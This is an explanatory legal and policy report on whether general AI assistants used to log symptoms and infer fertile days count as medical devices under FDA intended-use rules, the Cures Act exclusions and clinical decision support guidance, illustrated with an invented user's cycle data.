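# Regulating general AI assistants that people use to track symptoms and fertility

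## How people use general assistants to track symptoms and fertility

A general assistant is a chatbot that its maker offers for any task. It is built on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write its own replies. Well-known examples are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft). People ask them for letters, recipes and computer code, and also ask about their own bodies. Some users keep a diary in the assistant. They tell it where it hurts, how they slept or on which day their period began, and weeks later ask it to look back over the entries. This is symptom logging, the recording of symptoms, measurements or dates over time in order to recall or compare them. Entries about the menstrual cycle can also be used for fertility inference, which means estimating ovulation, fertile days or a possible pregnancy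 from dates, temperatures, tests or symptoms. The fertile days, together called the fertile window, are the roughly six days ending on the day of ovulation when intercourse can lead to pregnancy.

Software for tracking symptoms and fertility existed long before general assistants. Period trackers record dates and predict the next period, and a few companies sell apps as contraception. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom treat some of this software as a medical device, so its makers must follow rules on safety and evidence. Regulators have usually not treated general assistants this way, even though a user can type the same dates into either and ask the same question.

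### What turns a chatbot into a tracking tool

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If a user reports a headache in March, the model has no record of it in a new conversation in April unless something supplies the earlier text again. The features that make tracking possible mostly work by supplying that text.

The crudest method is to keep a single conversation going. The user adds a line each morning, and the model processes it together with the earlier ones. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US residents who had asked general chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. These users said that one attraction was being able to revisit past conversations. But a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the oldest entries in a very long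 conversation may drop out.

Saved memory stores short notes from what the user has typed and adds them to later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who is trying to sleep better because of an early work schedule, a goal ChatGPT can then take into account in other chats. Microsoft's Copilot has a more structured version called a Health Profile, which *About Copilot Health* describes as a summary of age, sex, health history and goals that the user edits by typing instructions. Notes like these are better suited to individual facts about a person than to a cycle record, which is a series of dated entries.

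File uploads fill part of that gap. A user can photograph a paper temperature chart or upload a laboratory report for the model to work from. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also run a stored prompt at a set time, so a user can schedule a daily reminder to log her temperature. OpenAI's health feature in ChatGPT can send unprompted updates when new medical records arrive or when the software detects a new trend in a user's Apple Health data.

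Apple Health stores measurements from watches, rings and apps on an iPhone, and users who link it to ChatGPT don't have to type them in. Data from Oura, WHOOP or Garmin devices can reach ChatGPT this way. Apple grants access by category, so a user can share her heart rate but withhold her menstrual cycles and sexual activity, according to iDrop News' *OpenAI Beats Apple to the Punch with ‘ChatGPT Health’*. ChatGPT cannot write to Apple Health, and the profile that users can correct by chatting covers conditions, medicines and family history. A period date typed into a conversation therefore stays in ChatGPT and doesn't update the phone's cycle record, so someone who tracks her periods in both places can end up with conflicting records.

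### The health modes and their stated purposes

During 2026 several firms gathered these features into health modes, separate parts of a general assistant offered for health questions. OpenAI announced the first on 7 January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). It was a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory, to which users could connect medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. Health information would not carry over into ordinary chats. OpenAI gave access to a small group of early users, none of them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said the product was meant to help people with everyday questions and with understanding "patterns over time", but that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

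In the version that OpenAI released to US adults on 23 July, ChatGPT can draw on connected health data in any conversation, not only in the special space, if the user permits it. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company made this change because more than 70% of the early testers' health conversations had taken place outside that space, when health questions came up in the middle of other things, such as planning a meal. At launch, ChatGPT asked for permission each time by default. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to the looser "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI has kept the statement about diagnosis and treatment.

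For someone tracking her cycle, the July change matters more than the January launch. The health mode is largely no longer separate from other chats, so she can ask about fertile days between two requests for recipes and the assistant can still use her health records. If the early testers are typical, a regulator who looked only at the health tab would miss most of the health conversations.

Anthropic chose from the start not to build a separate space. In January it let paying US subscribers connect Claude to their health records and laboratory results, and to Apple Health and its Android counterpart. Anthropic said Claude could then summarise users' medical history, explain test results, detect patterns across fitness and health measurements, and prepare questions for appointments. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI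 both stress their tools are not for diagnosis.

Copilot Health, which Microsoft offers in preview to adult US subscribers, is also a dedicated space. It links to wearables and to records from a network of more than 50,000 US provider organisations, and its home page shows cards with trends and suggestions based on the user's data. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* has the broadest disclaimer of the three: the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent diseases or other conditions". Yet Microsoft also invites users to talk through "what your symptoms might mean". On these pages, none of the three firms advertises contraception or conception as a purpose or explicitly rules either out. How much weight a disclaimer carries is a legal question about intended use.

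### How many people do this

Good figures exist for health questions in general, and the largest come from the companies. In January 2026, OpenAI estimated from its own analysis of de-identified conversations that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In July it gave the number as more than 300 million. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) gives a daily figure of more than 40 million for January. EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights* gives Microsoft's count of 50 million health questions a day, but that includes Bing searches, so it is a weaker measure of assistant use. No outsider can check these totals, and "wellness" may include a lot of dieting and exercise.

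Surveys of US adults give a steadier picture, and they agree with one another quite closely.

| Who counted | When and how | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Health | 8,000 adults, December 2025 | 32% had used AI chatbots for health questions, up from 16% a year earlier |
| KFF | Poll, 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 32% turned to AI for health information and advice |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, 22 to 28 June 2026 | 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons |

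The Pew survey *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) is the most useful here because it covers people's reasons for using chatbots for health. It found that 25% of adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. It also found that 18% use them for health information they feel uncomfortable talking about, which may well include sex and periods. Use is highest at the ages when fertility matters most, at 44% of adults under 30 and 40% of those aged 30 to 49.

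There is less evidence about people using AI to keep a log of symptoms than about people asking about a symptom once. Rock Health's survey, as summarised in HLTH's *Rock Health Survey Highlights Surge in AI Health Use* (2026), found that 64% of those who used AI for health did so weekly, which works out at about a fifth of all adults. Nearly three-quarters of those who used AI for health used general tools such as ChatGPT, and 5% used a chatbot from a healthcare provider. A poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 41% of those who used AI for health information, or 13% of the public, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Tracking needs both regular use and sharing of personal information, but neither survey covered whether people track their symptoms or fertility.

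Conversation logs should be better evidence than surveys, since they record what people typed. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that consumers around the world had with Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. They used a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details, and a classifier to sort the conversations into 12 categories. Nearly one in five involved the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions, or those of someone in their care. Symptom questions alone made up 11% of the total, and 14.6% of these concerned recurring or long-term symptoms, or about 1.6% of all the health conversations. That share is the closest measure of symptom tracking in the data, but it is a rough one, since someone can ask about a recurring pain without logging it. The researchers also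 counted conversations rather than people, so a user who started a new thread every morning would look like many separate users.

There seems to be no published figure for the use of general assistants to track periods or infer fertility. Neither subject appears among Pew's eight reasons, Microsoft's 12 categories or the most common topics Microsoft lists within them. The closest figure comes from a March 2026 YouGov survey of over 2,000 UK women for the gynaecological cancer charity The Eve Appeal, reported in *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms* (2026). Of the women who had experienced gynaecological health problems, 9% had sought information or advice from an AI platform, slightly more than had gone to social media. Because this figure covers only questions about problems, it would miss a healthy woman who logs her cycle in order to conceive.

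Two other surveys hint that only a minority of people track their cycles with assistants, though neither asked about it directly. In *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, contraceptives were among the topics respondents least often raised with ChatGPT. *Beyond awareness* surveyed women in Palestine about polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition that often makes periods irregular. Most of those who used AI did so rarely or about once a month, and only 5.4% used it daily.

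Kaleva and colleagues interviewed people who use general assistants to track symptoms and fertility. Some had typed in the start and end dates of their cycles to find their fertile days. One, in Tennessee, had asked Copilot about her cycles and fertility window. Another, in Indiana, had used Copilot for fertility tracking as birth control. Both states ban abortion, so a wrong answer could have worse consequences for these two users than for someone elsewhere. Ten of the 18 interviewees had made health decisions based on what a chatbot told them, and some had changed their contraception, in certain cases to methods based on fertile days. The researchers chose their sample for variety, so its proportions can't be generalized to the population.

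### An example user

Since real diaries of this kind are private, an invented person will stand in for them. She is an adult who keeps her records in a general assistant. Her last five cycles lasted 27, 31, 28, 33 and 29 days, counted from the first day of one period to the day before the next. The average is 29.6 days, and the longest cycle exceeds the shortest by six. She also logs pelvic pain when she has it and takes her temperature every morning. Over a few weeks she makes six requests in the same thread:

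- **A.** Store these dates.
- **B.** Show me the trend.
- **C.** What could be causing this pain?
- **D.** Which days are best for conceiving?
- **E.** Is tonight safe without contraception?
- **F.** Should I change the dose of my medicine?

Requests D and E use the same estimate of when she ovulates. She may lose a month if the answer to D is wrong, and she may become pregnant if the answer to E is wrong.

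### Basic vocabulary of medical devices

US law defines a device by its intended use, so the term can cover a program with no hardware of its own. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, quote the core of the definition from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act: an article intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The definition also covers articles intended to affect the structure or any function of the body, which matters for contraception because pregnancy is not a disease.

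Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. A contraception app on an ordinary phone can be SaMD, but the program inside an insulin pump is not, because it is part of the pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its rules separately to each software function (each distinct thing a product does), so one product can contain some functions that are devices and others that are not.

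The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk) (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Makers in every class must meet requirements such as registering with the agency and reporting harmful events, and the requirements are stricter for higher-risk classes. The European Union and the United Kingdom also classify devices by risk, but they use their own categories.

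Authorisation is a regulator's permission to sell a device, given after a review. Many low-risk devices do not need it. The United States has three main routes to authorisation. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to Class III devices and requires clinical evidence. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, but apparently none that use generative AI, the type of AI used in general assistants.

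### One fixed function, or whatever the user asks for

These rules developed around products whose functions someone could list before the first sale. Apple's *Track your period with Cycle Tracking* describes such a product. The user logs her periods, and the software can notify her when her next period or fertile window is approaching. It could handle request A and give the example user dates relevant to request D, but she could not use it for request F. A chatbot can also have a narrow function. The period-tracking company Clue has built one into its app. Clue's *How does the chat work?* explains that the chatbot answers from the user's own tracking data, on topics such as cycle length and variation, and that Clue designed it not to draw on websites.

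A general assistant has no fixed list of features. The model that stores a user's period dates will also answer questions about her pain, fertile days and medicine, even if the company never built a fertility feature. Her request determines the function, so the same software would give tax advice if she asked about tax.

Developers can narrow the range of uses by training a model to decline some requests, or to add a warning and send the user to a doctor. Anthropic says it designs Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals for personal guidance. But these limits depend on the model's response, which can vary with the wording of the request and from day to day. Users can't make request F in Apple's tracker because it has no place to type it.

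## Deciding what a general assistant is intended for

Under US law, a chatbot becomes a medical device if the firm responsible for it intends it for a medical purpose, not merely because it can estimate fertile days. Judging an assistant therefore requires working out which purposes count as medical and then what the firm intends, whatever the firm says. Intent is hard to establish for general assistants because their makers offer them for almost any use but disclaim the medical ones.

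### Which purposes make a product a device

The device definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act begins with a list that includes instruments, machines, implants and any "similar or related article". Software can meet the definition, and FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) applies it the same way whether a program runs on a phone, a desktop computer or a remote server.

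The article must also have a medical purpose. It can be meant to deal with disease, or to affect the body's structure or "any function of the body", which can include contraception. The definition covers diagnosis of "disease or other conditions", so a product that detects pregnancy can be a diagnostic device too.

Request C, about the example user's pelvic pain, is for something close to a diagnosis, and request F is about treatment. Request E is about preventing pregnancy, which involves a function of the body. Request D could count as diagnosis or as concerning a bodily function, since ovulation is both a bodily function and something to detect. Storing dates (A) and showing a trend (B) have no medical purpose until someone draws a medical conclusion from them.

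Read literally, "any function of the body" would cover nearly everything. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), a case about the same phrase in the definition of a drug, the D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier court's remark that anything that stimulates the senses affects a bodily function, and that Congress can't have meant to go so far. It also cited a government lawyer who had concluded that a self-defence spray was no more a drug than pistols and bullets were. An assistant's maker could similarly argue that a date on a screen doesn't affect a user's body until she acts on it. But regulators already treat some contraception apps as devices, and those apps also affect the body only through what the user does with the dates they show.

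Congress has excluded some software functions from the definition of a medical device, and FDA has a separate policy for low-risk wellness products. Both matter only if the product would otherwise have a medical intended use.

### Reading the current rule on intent

Section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations currently defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). "Objective" means that FDA or a court infers the intent from evidence and need not take the firm's word for it. One trial judge told a jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information.

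FDA's 2022 software guidance quotes an outdated version of this rule in a footnote, although the current text had taken effect on 1 September 2021. The old text ended with a sentence requiring a manufacturer to provide labelling for any other use it knew buyers would make of its device. FDA has deleted that sentence and added "design or composition" to the kinds of evidence that can show intent. A reader who relied on the footnote would give a firm's knowledge too much weight and might overlook design.

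FDA explained the changes in the Federal Register (2021) and gave many examples of evidence that it or the courts had considered. Some appear below, next to the nearest equivalents for an assistant.

| Kind of evidence | Examples from FDA and the courts | Where to look in a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Labels, advertising, staff statements, a product name such as "CardioCalm" | Product pages, app-store text, feature names, prompts that the firm suggests |
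| Design | A stent with dimensions that suit a use its maker doesn't mention | Fields for period dates, links to medical records, alerts about trends |
| Circumstances of distribution | Laughing gas on sale outside a rock concert | Partnerships with clinics, instructions to sales staff |
| Known use | Customers who smoke "incense" to get high | The firm's own usage analysis, complaints from users |

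The evidence doesn't have to come from all four rows. FDA says that a single item can be enough to establish the intended use in some cases, while others require several together.

### What a firm's knowledge proves

The sentence that FDA deleted had worried makers of approved products, because doctors often use a drug or device for a purpose that FDA has not reviewed. Firms argued that merely knowing about such a use could require them to add new labelling, which would make it unlawful to keep selling the product without further approval. FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015, rewrote it instead in a 2017 rule that never took effect, and removed it in 2021. It also added that a firm does not intend an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way.

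This protection does not cover a general assistant that FDA has never authorised and that lay people use. It covers only devices that FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or has exempted from premarket notification. FDA confirmed in a footnote that its position applies only to products already legally marketed for at least one medical use. The protection is also limited to use by health care providers, defined as people licensed or otherwise authorised by a state to use medical products professionally. Even if OpenAI obtained clearance for one function of ChatGPT, the protection wouldn't cover patients' use of it at home.

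But the lack of this protection does not establish that a firm has a medical intent. The firm's knowledge is still only one piece of evidence, and *Action on Smoking and Health* suggests that it is weak by itself. The campaign group of that name petitioned FDA in 1977 to regulate cigarettes as drugs. FDA refused because the sellers made no health claims, and the group had evidence only of why smokers smoked. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, holding that consumers' use can establish a seller's intent by itself only if they use the product "predominantly and in fact nearly exclusively" for the relevant purpose.

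A whole assistant could hardly meet the standard of nearly exclusive use, since people also use it for letters, recipes and code. A health mode comes closer, but how close depends on the measure. In the Pew survey, about three-quarters of those who used chatbots for health had wanted to know what was causing symptoms, but symptom questions made up only 11% of Microsoft's sample of health conversations. Neither figure shows nearly exclusive use. A regulator could instead argue that FDA judges each software function separately, and that everyone who uses a symptom-answering function uses it for symptoms. But no separate part of a general assistant answers symptom questions, so the regulator would be assuming what it has to prove.

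The cigarette case gives assistant makers only limited support. The court deferred to FDA's decision not to act, and did not decide whether FDA could have claimed authority over cigarettes on the same evidence. FDA itself takes a broader view of consumer use. In the Federal Register, it cites a 1976 congressional report under which the government may consider how people use a product in deciding whether it is a device. It also cites a case in which a manufacturer denied that its surgeons' gloves were for medical procedures. The gloves' only customer, the US government, bought them only for medical use, and the court found that they were devices.

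### Disclaimers and circumstances in the courts

Courts have often refused to accept a disclaimer at face value. A federal appeals court held that imitation cocaine was a drug because of the overall circumstances, even though its sellers had labelled it as incense and "not for drug use". The owner of a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, and others who worked there were convicted over synthetic marijuana that they sold as incense or potpourri, marked "not for human consumption". FDA has taken the same approach to devices. Its 2020 proposal for the current rule described products labelled as laser pointers or hyperbaric chambers that, according to other evidence, their makers or distributors intended as treatments for conditions such as cancer and autism.

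A court may find an intended use even if the seller makes no claim. In *U.S. v. Travia* (2001), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, prosecutors charged several people with distributing laughing gas at a concert at RFK Stadium. The judge reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the sellers needed no label because buyers knew from the surroundings what the gas was for. The missing label might even strengthen the evidence that they were selling a drug.

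These precedents show that a sentence such as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" doesn't settle what a product is intended for. They are less useful for showing that a general assistant is a device. People who bought balloons of gas in a stadium car park weren't planning to whip cream, and people who bought the "incense" weren't planning to perfume their homes. In each case the innocent purpose was a pretence, which left only the drug use. A general assistant's other purposes are real and account for much of its use.

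FDA also says that claims may matter especially for a product with no physiological effect of its own, which probably helps the firms. Honey, for example, became a drug in one case because the seller promoted it as a cure for various ailments. A synthetic drug acts on the body regardless of its label. Text on a screen has no such direct effect, so a court would probably want to know what the firm had said about it.

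### 23andMe and WHOOP

In two warning letters, FDA applied the test to health information sold to consumers. A warning letter states FDA's position and is not a court ruling.

FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) to the genetic testing company 23andMe relied on the company's own claims about its service. The agency quoted the company's website, which offered "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions" from a saliva sample. FDA also cited the site's description of the service as a "first step in prevention", according to Bio-IT World's *FDA to 23andMe* (2013). It was particularly concerned about the company's assessment of BRCA genes, variants of which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Because the company had made so many claims itself, FDA hardly needed to consider how customers used the reports.

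FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, objected to a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. WHOOP had met FDA staff twice in May 2025 and written to them in June to explain why it thought the feature was not a medical device. FDA disagreed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing* (2025), FDA reasoned that the feature's intended use was medical because estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. On this view, a result can be so closely tied to a medical purpose that providing it shows medical intent.

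That reasoning could matter a great deal for fertility inference. People want an estimate of their fertile window mainly to conceive or to avoid conceiving, so a firm that built a feature to produce one would struggle to claim it intended neither use. But the WHOOP letter is weak support for the argument. WHOOP refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported, and FDA later dropped the letter, according to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. WHOOP had also built and named that feature for one particular measurement, whereas a general assistant that estimates fertile days because a user asks has no such feature.

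### The argument that ChatGPT Health is already a device

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center in May 2026, argue that FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as a device now. They say that one medical function is enough to bring a product under FDA's authority, even if another function only supports a healthy lifestyle. They also argue that OpenAI's disclaimer cannot settle what the product is for, because FDA may consider any relevant source. OpenAI knows that people routinely bring it health questions, and some will use the product to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. They argue that if OpenAI has not built in guardrails to stop them, this omission is an intentional feature of the design. They conclude that the intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and that FDA should be obliged to act.

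The first half of this argument is sound. Section 801.4 allows FDA to consider design and known use as well as the disclaimer. Martin and Peile assume that people will seek diagnoses, and the Pew figures support that assumption.

The inference from missing guardrails to intent is much weaker. FDA's examples of design evidence are things that a maker put in, such as a stent's dimensions or a coating known to change how blood vessels calcify. An omission is harder to interpret, because a firm may leave out a restriction for many reasons, including to avoid blocking useful answers. The argument also makes a product's legal status depend on how often the model refuses requests. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse every request for a diagnosis, the company would have good evidence that it did not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis. A model that refused nine times in ten would be much harder to classify.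 Under FDA's settled practice for functions that a maker has locked, the agency may not review them, but the maker must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking them. Training a model to refuse is less definite than locking a function, because a differently worded request may still get an answer.

A firm may also worry that adding warnings about fertile days would prove it knew people were asking about them. FDA has addressed a similar worry about drugs. If a company sends doctors extra safety information to reduce the risks of an unapproved use of an approved drug, FDA does not count that as evidence that the company intends the use. This doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, which aren't approved drugs and whose users aren't doctors, but it would be odd for FDA to treat a contraception warning to a lay user more harshly.

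The claim that FDA must act goes too far. In *Action on Smoking and Health*, the court upheld FDA's refusal to regulate, and FDA says in its software guidance that it will oversee only device functions that could put a patient at risk if they didn't work properly. Martin and Peile do address risk, arguing that ChatGPT Health differs from medical websites such as WebMD because it fits its answers to the user's own records, which makes a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

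The firms' own features and advertising are better evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI connects its assistant to medical records and can alert users to new trends in their data. Microsoft invites users of Copilot Health to discuss what their symptoms might mean. FDA has relied on deliberate features and statements of this kind before.

### Phones, search engines and notebooks

An obvious objection to Martin and Peile is that if a known medical use and a lack of guardrails were enough to make a product a medical device, search engines and paper notebooks would be devices too. Search companies know that people type in their symptoms, and women have long written their period dates in notebooks without stationery companies trying to prevent it.

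FDA's guidance avoids this result for general-purpose products. For example, an app that switches on a phone's light is not a device if its maker intends it to illuminate objects in general. If the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, an instrument for looking into the eye. FDA also says it would not regulate ordinary consumer use of smartphones, and a phone company does not become a device manufacturer just because its phones can run medical apps.

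How closely a general assistant resembles a phone is debatable. A phone maker supplies the hardware that runs another company's medical app, and that company is responsible for the app. When the example user asks whether tonight is safe, the assistant itself produces the answer, with no other company involved. FDA says its approach depends on what software does, not on the platform, so calling an assistant a platform would not be enough to exempt it. The light is a closer comparison because it is a single product with a general ability, and its status depends on what its maker promotes it for.

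The notebook and the search engine also differ from an assistant, but the differences mainly affect risk. A notebook only stores dates, and a conventional search engine returns pages written for a general audience. An assistant can turn five cycle lengths and a month of temperatures into advice for one woman about one night, and a mistake could cause a pregnancy. That is a good reason to worry about the answer, but it does not by itself show that the firm intended the assistant for contraception, because the same ability lets the assistant turn a year of receipts into tax advice.

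### Three designs compared

In plain chat, the example user pastes in her cycle lengths and makes request E. The firm offers a tool for any question, and nothing in the tool's design is specific to health. The firm may well know that people ask such questions, but under the standard in the cigarette case that is not enough, so contraception is very probably not an intended use. Advertising could change that without any change to the model, because under section 801.4 a product's intended uses can change after it goes on sale. If the firm ran an advertisement in which a woman asked the chatbot for her safe days, the example user would then be using the same software for an intended use.

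Memory makes tracking practical, but it is weak evidence that the firm intends the assistant for tracking, as long as it stores whatever a user wants. Who set up the tracking is better evidence. If a user tells the assistant to save her dates and remind her each morning to take her temperature, the tracker is her own idea. If the firm adds a box for the first day of her last period, or offers "When am I most fertile?" as a suggested prompt, the firm has expressed a purpose. An unprompted message that her fertile window opens tomorrow would be even stronger evidence of that purpose.

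The evidence of a medical intended use is strongest for a health mode linked to records, but it varies by request. For the pelvic pain in request C, there is a serious case that the intended use is medical. The mode has health in its name and draws on records and test results, and Microsoft invites users of its version to talk about symptoms. That invitation is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's broad disclaimer, and FDA could reasonably give the invitation more weight. OpenAI's position is somewhat better because its wording about everyday questions and patterns over time is more cautious. The case is weaker for request F, because none of the three firms promotes changing a dose when describing its health features, and the disclaimers about treatment have more force.

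There is less evidence of intended purpose for requests D and E. The firms neither advertise help with conception or contraception nor rule it out. A user can give ChatGPT access to her menstrual data in Apple Health, but this is one of many categories of data and is weak evidence of what OpenAI intends ChatGPT to do with the dates. Current health modes may therefore be closer to being devices for diagnosing pain than devices for contraception, although a wrong answer about contraception could do as much harm. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that only the health tab has a health purpose, because ChatGPT can use the same records outside that tab, for example to answer a question in a chat about recipes.

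If a function turns out to be a device, a disclaimer may add to the firm's problems. US rules require adequate directions for use, which the eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines as directions that let a lay person use the device safely for its intended purposes. A statement that the product is not for contraception contains no directions for using it safely as a contraceptive. If FDA established that contraception was an intended use, the firm could lack both these directions and any authorisation it needed.

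### When another firm builds the tracker

Suppose a small company sells a cycle tracker that sends each user's dates to OpenAI's or Anthropic's model and shows the reply under the small company's own brand. The company has decided what the tracker is for and has written its labelling. If the tracker is a medical device, the company is its manufacturer. Under FDA's guidance, anyone who assembles an app from ready-made software and markets it as a medical app is a manufacturer. The company is still the manufacturer if it hires a contractor to write the code, because FDA assigns that role to the firm that set the specifications, not the developer that carried them out.

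The model's supplier is probably not a manufacturer in this arrangement. FDA's guidance excludes from that category those who provide tools, services or infrastructure for a medical app, such as cloud hosting, software development kits and general-purpose information technology. But FDA last revised the guidance in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its examples is a service that writes the medical answer itself. A supplier that sells access to its model for any purpose has a good claim to the exclusion. Its claim would be much weaker if it advertised the model to fertility companies as a way to calculate fertile days, or helped write the tracker's specifications.

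It is less clear who the manufacturer is if the developer builds the tracker inside the assistant, as a customised version that other users can open. FDA does not regard an app store as a manufacturer if it only distributes other firms' products, but the assistant's company would also run the model that answers users. FDA's definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who creates a system that gives users a device function through a subscription or an online service. The developer is the more obvious manufacturer because it named the tracker and described its purpose, but FDA could argue that the assistant's company helped make it.

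A doctor who sets up such a tracker for her own patients is not a manufacturer under the guidance, even if colleagues in her practice give it to their own patients. She becomes one if she promotes it for general use by other doctors. The example user has also built a tracker by typing instructions into a chat. She doesn't market it, so the assistant's maker is the only firm whose intent FDA could examine.

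## Sorting the assistant's functions under US device rules

A medical purpose can make a function a device, but Congress has excluded some kinds of software from the device definition, and FDA has said it will not regulate some of the rest. One assistant can therefore combine functions that are not devices, functions that FDA chooses not to regulate, and functions that need authorisation.

Sorting the assistant's functions starts with deciding what counts as one function. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", which may be the whole intended use or part of it. For example, a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions (FDA, 2020). Because the definition depends on purpose, not code, an assistant can have many functions even if a single language model performs them all.

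Deciding how finely to divide the purposes is harder. The same assistant can be described broadly as "answering questions", which sounds like one harmless function, or narrowly as "telling a woman whether she can have sex tonight without becoming pregnant", which sounds like a medical one. FDA's example divides a product by what it does with the data. Dividing requests A to F the same way would give six functions: storing data, showing a trend, explaining a symptom, estimating fertile days, advising on contraception and advising on a dose.

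### The order of the questions

For each function that might have a medical purpose, a reviewer can ask four questions and stop at the first yes:

1. Does an exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act apply? If so, the function is not a device.
2. Does FDA's general wellness policy apply? If so, FDA will not examine whether the function is a device.
3. Is the function on FDA's list for enforcement discretion, or very close to something on it? If so, it may be a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.
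4. Does it otherwise meet the device definition? If so, FDA probably regulates it actively, and the firm must find out which class it belongs to and whether it needs authorisation.

FDA's online questionnaire for software makers works similarly. Each result in *Step 7*, which separates enforcement discretion from active regulation, ends with an instruction to go back to Step 1 for any other function in the product.

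A firm has the most security if the answer to the first question is yes, because the exclusions are in a statute. The wellness policy and the enforcement discretion list are guidance, which FDA can revise and is not bound by. A function under enforcement discretion may still legally be a device, and FDA recommends that its maker follow the device quality rules anyway.

A firm unsure how the rules apply to its product can pay a fee and ask FDA in writing under section 513(g) of the Act. FDA generally replies within 60 days, but its letter is confidential, so outsiders may not know whether the maker of a general assistant has asked or what FDA told it.

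### What Congress excluded

The Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes some software functions from the device rules, including administrative support for healthcare facilities, encouraging a healthy lifestyle and serving as electronic patient records, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It also excludes software that only transfers, stores or displays test results and similar data, and some software that supports clinical decisions. The government can bring a function back under the device rules if, after notice and a period for comment, it finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

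The healthy-lifestyle exclusion covers software that encourages healthy living and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition. An assistant that suggests a bedtime or a walk easily qualifies. The exclusion does not cover the example user's question about pelvic pain, because the answer is about diagnosis. Contraception is also a poor fit because it prevents pregnancy, which is a condition, though not a disease. A firm could argue that trying to conceive is part of a healthy lifestyle, but estimating when a particular woman ovulates goes beyond encouraging healthy living.

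The exclusion for displaying data is relevant to health modes that connect to medical records. FDA applies it to software that shows laboratory results with general information about them, but not to software intended to interpret or analyse the results. If the example user has had a hormone test, an assistant can show her the result and explain what the hormone does without performing a device function. To tell her whether the result explains her irregular cycles, the assistant would have to interpret it. Anthropic promotes Claude's ability to explain test results, which could cover both kinds of answer.

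### Why the decision-support exclusion stops at professionals

The exclusion for decision support applies only to functions that meet all four criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), though it may initially seem the most useful exclusion for a chatbot that gives medical advice. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. It must let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

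Two of the four criteria in the statute refer to a health care professional, so a function intended for patients cannot meet them. The law-firm article *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that a 2019 draft of the guidance also considered patients and caregivers, whereas the final 2022 version dealt largely with professionals. In its current guidance, FDA states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. It adds that its other policies still apply to these functions, so some may come under enforcement discretion.

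The limit also has a practical reason, which is that a doctor can check a suggestion against her training and the guidelines, while most patients can't. FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, which it says gets worse when people have to act urgently. The example user has to act urgently when she asks about tonight.

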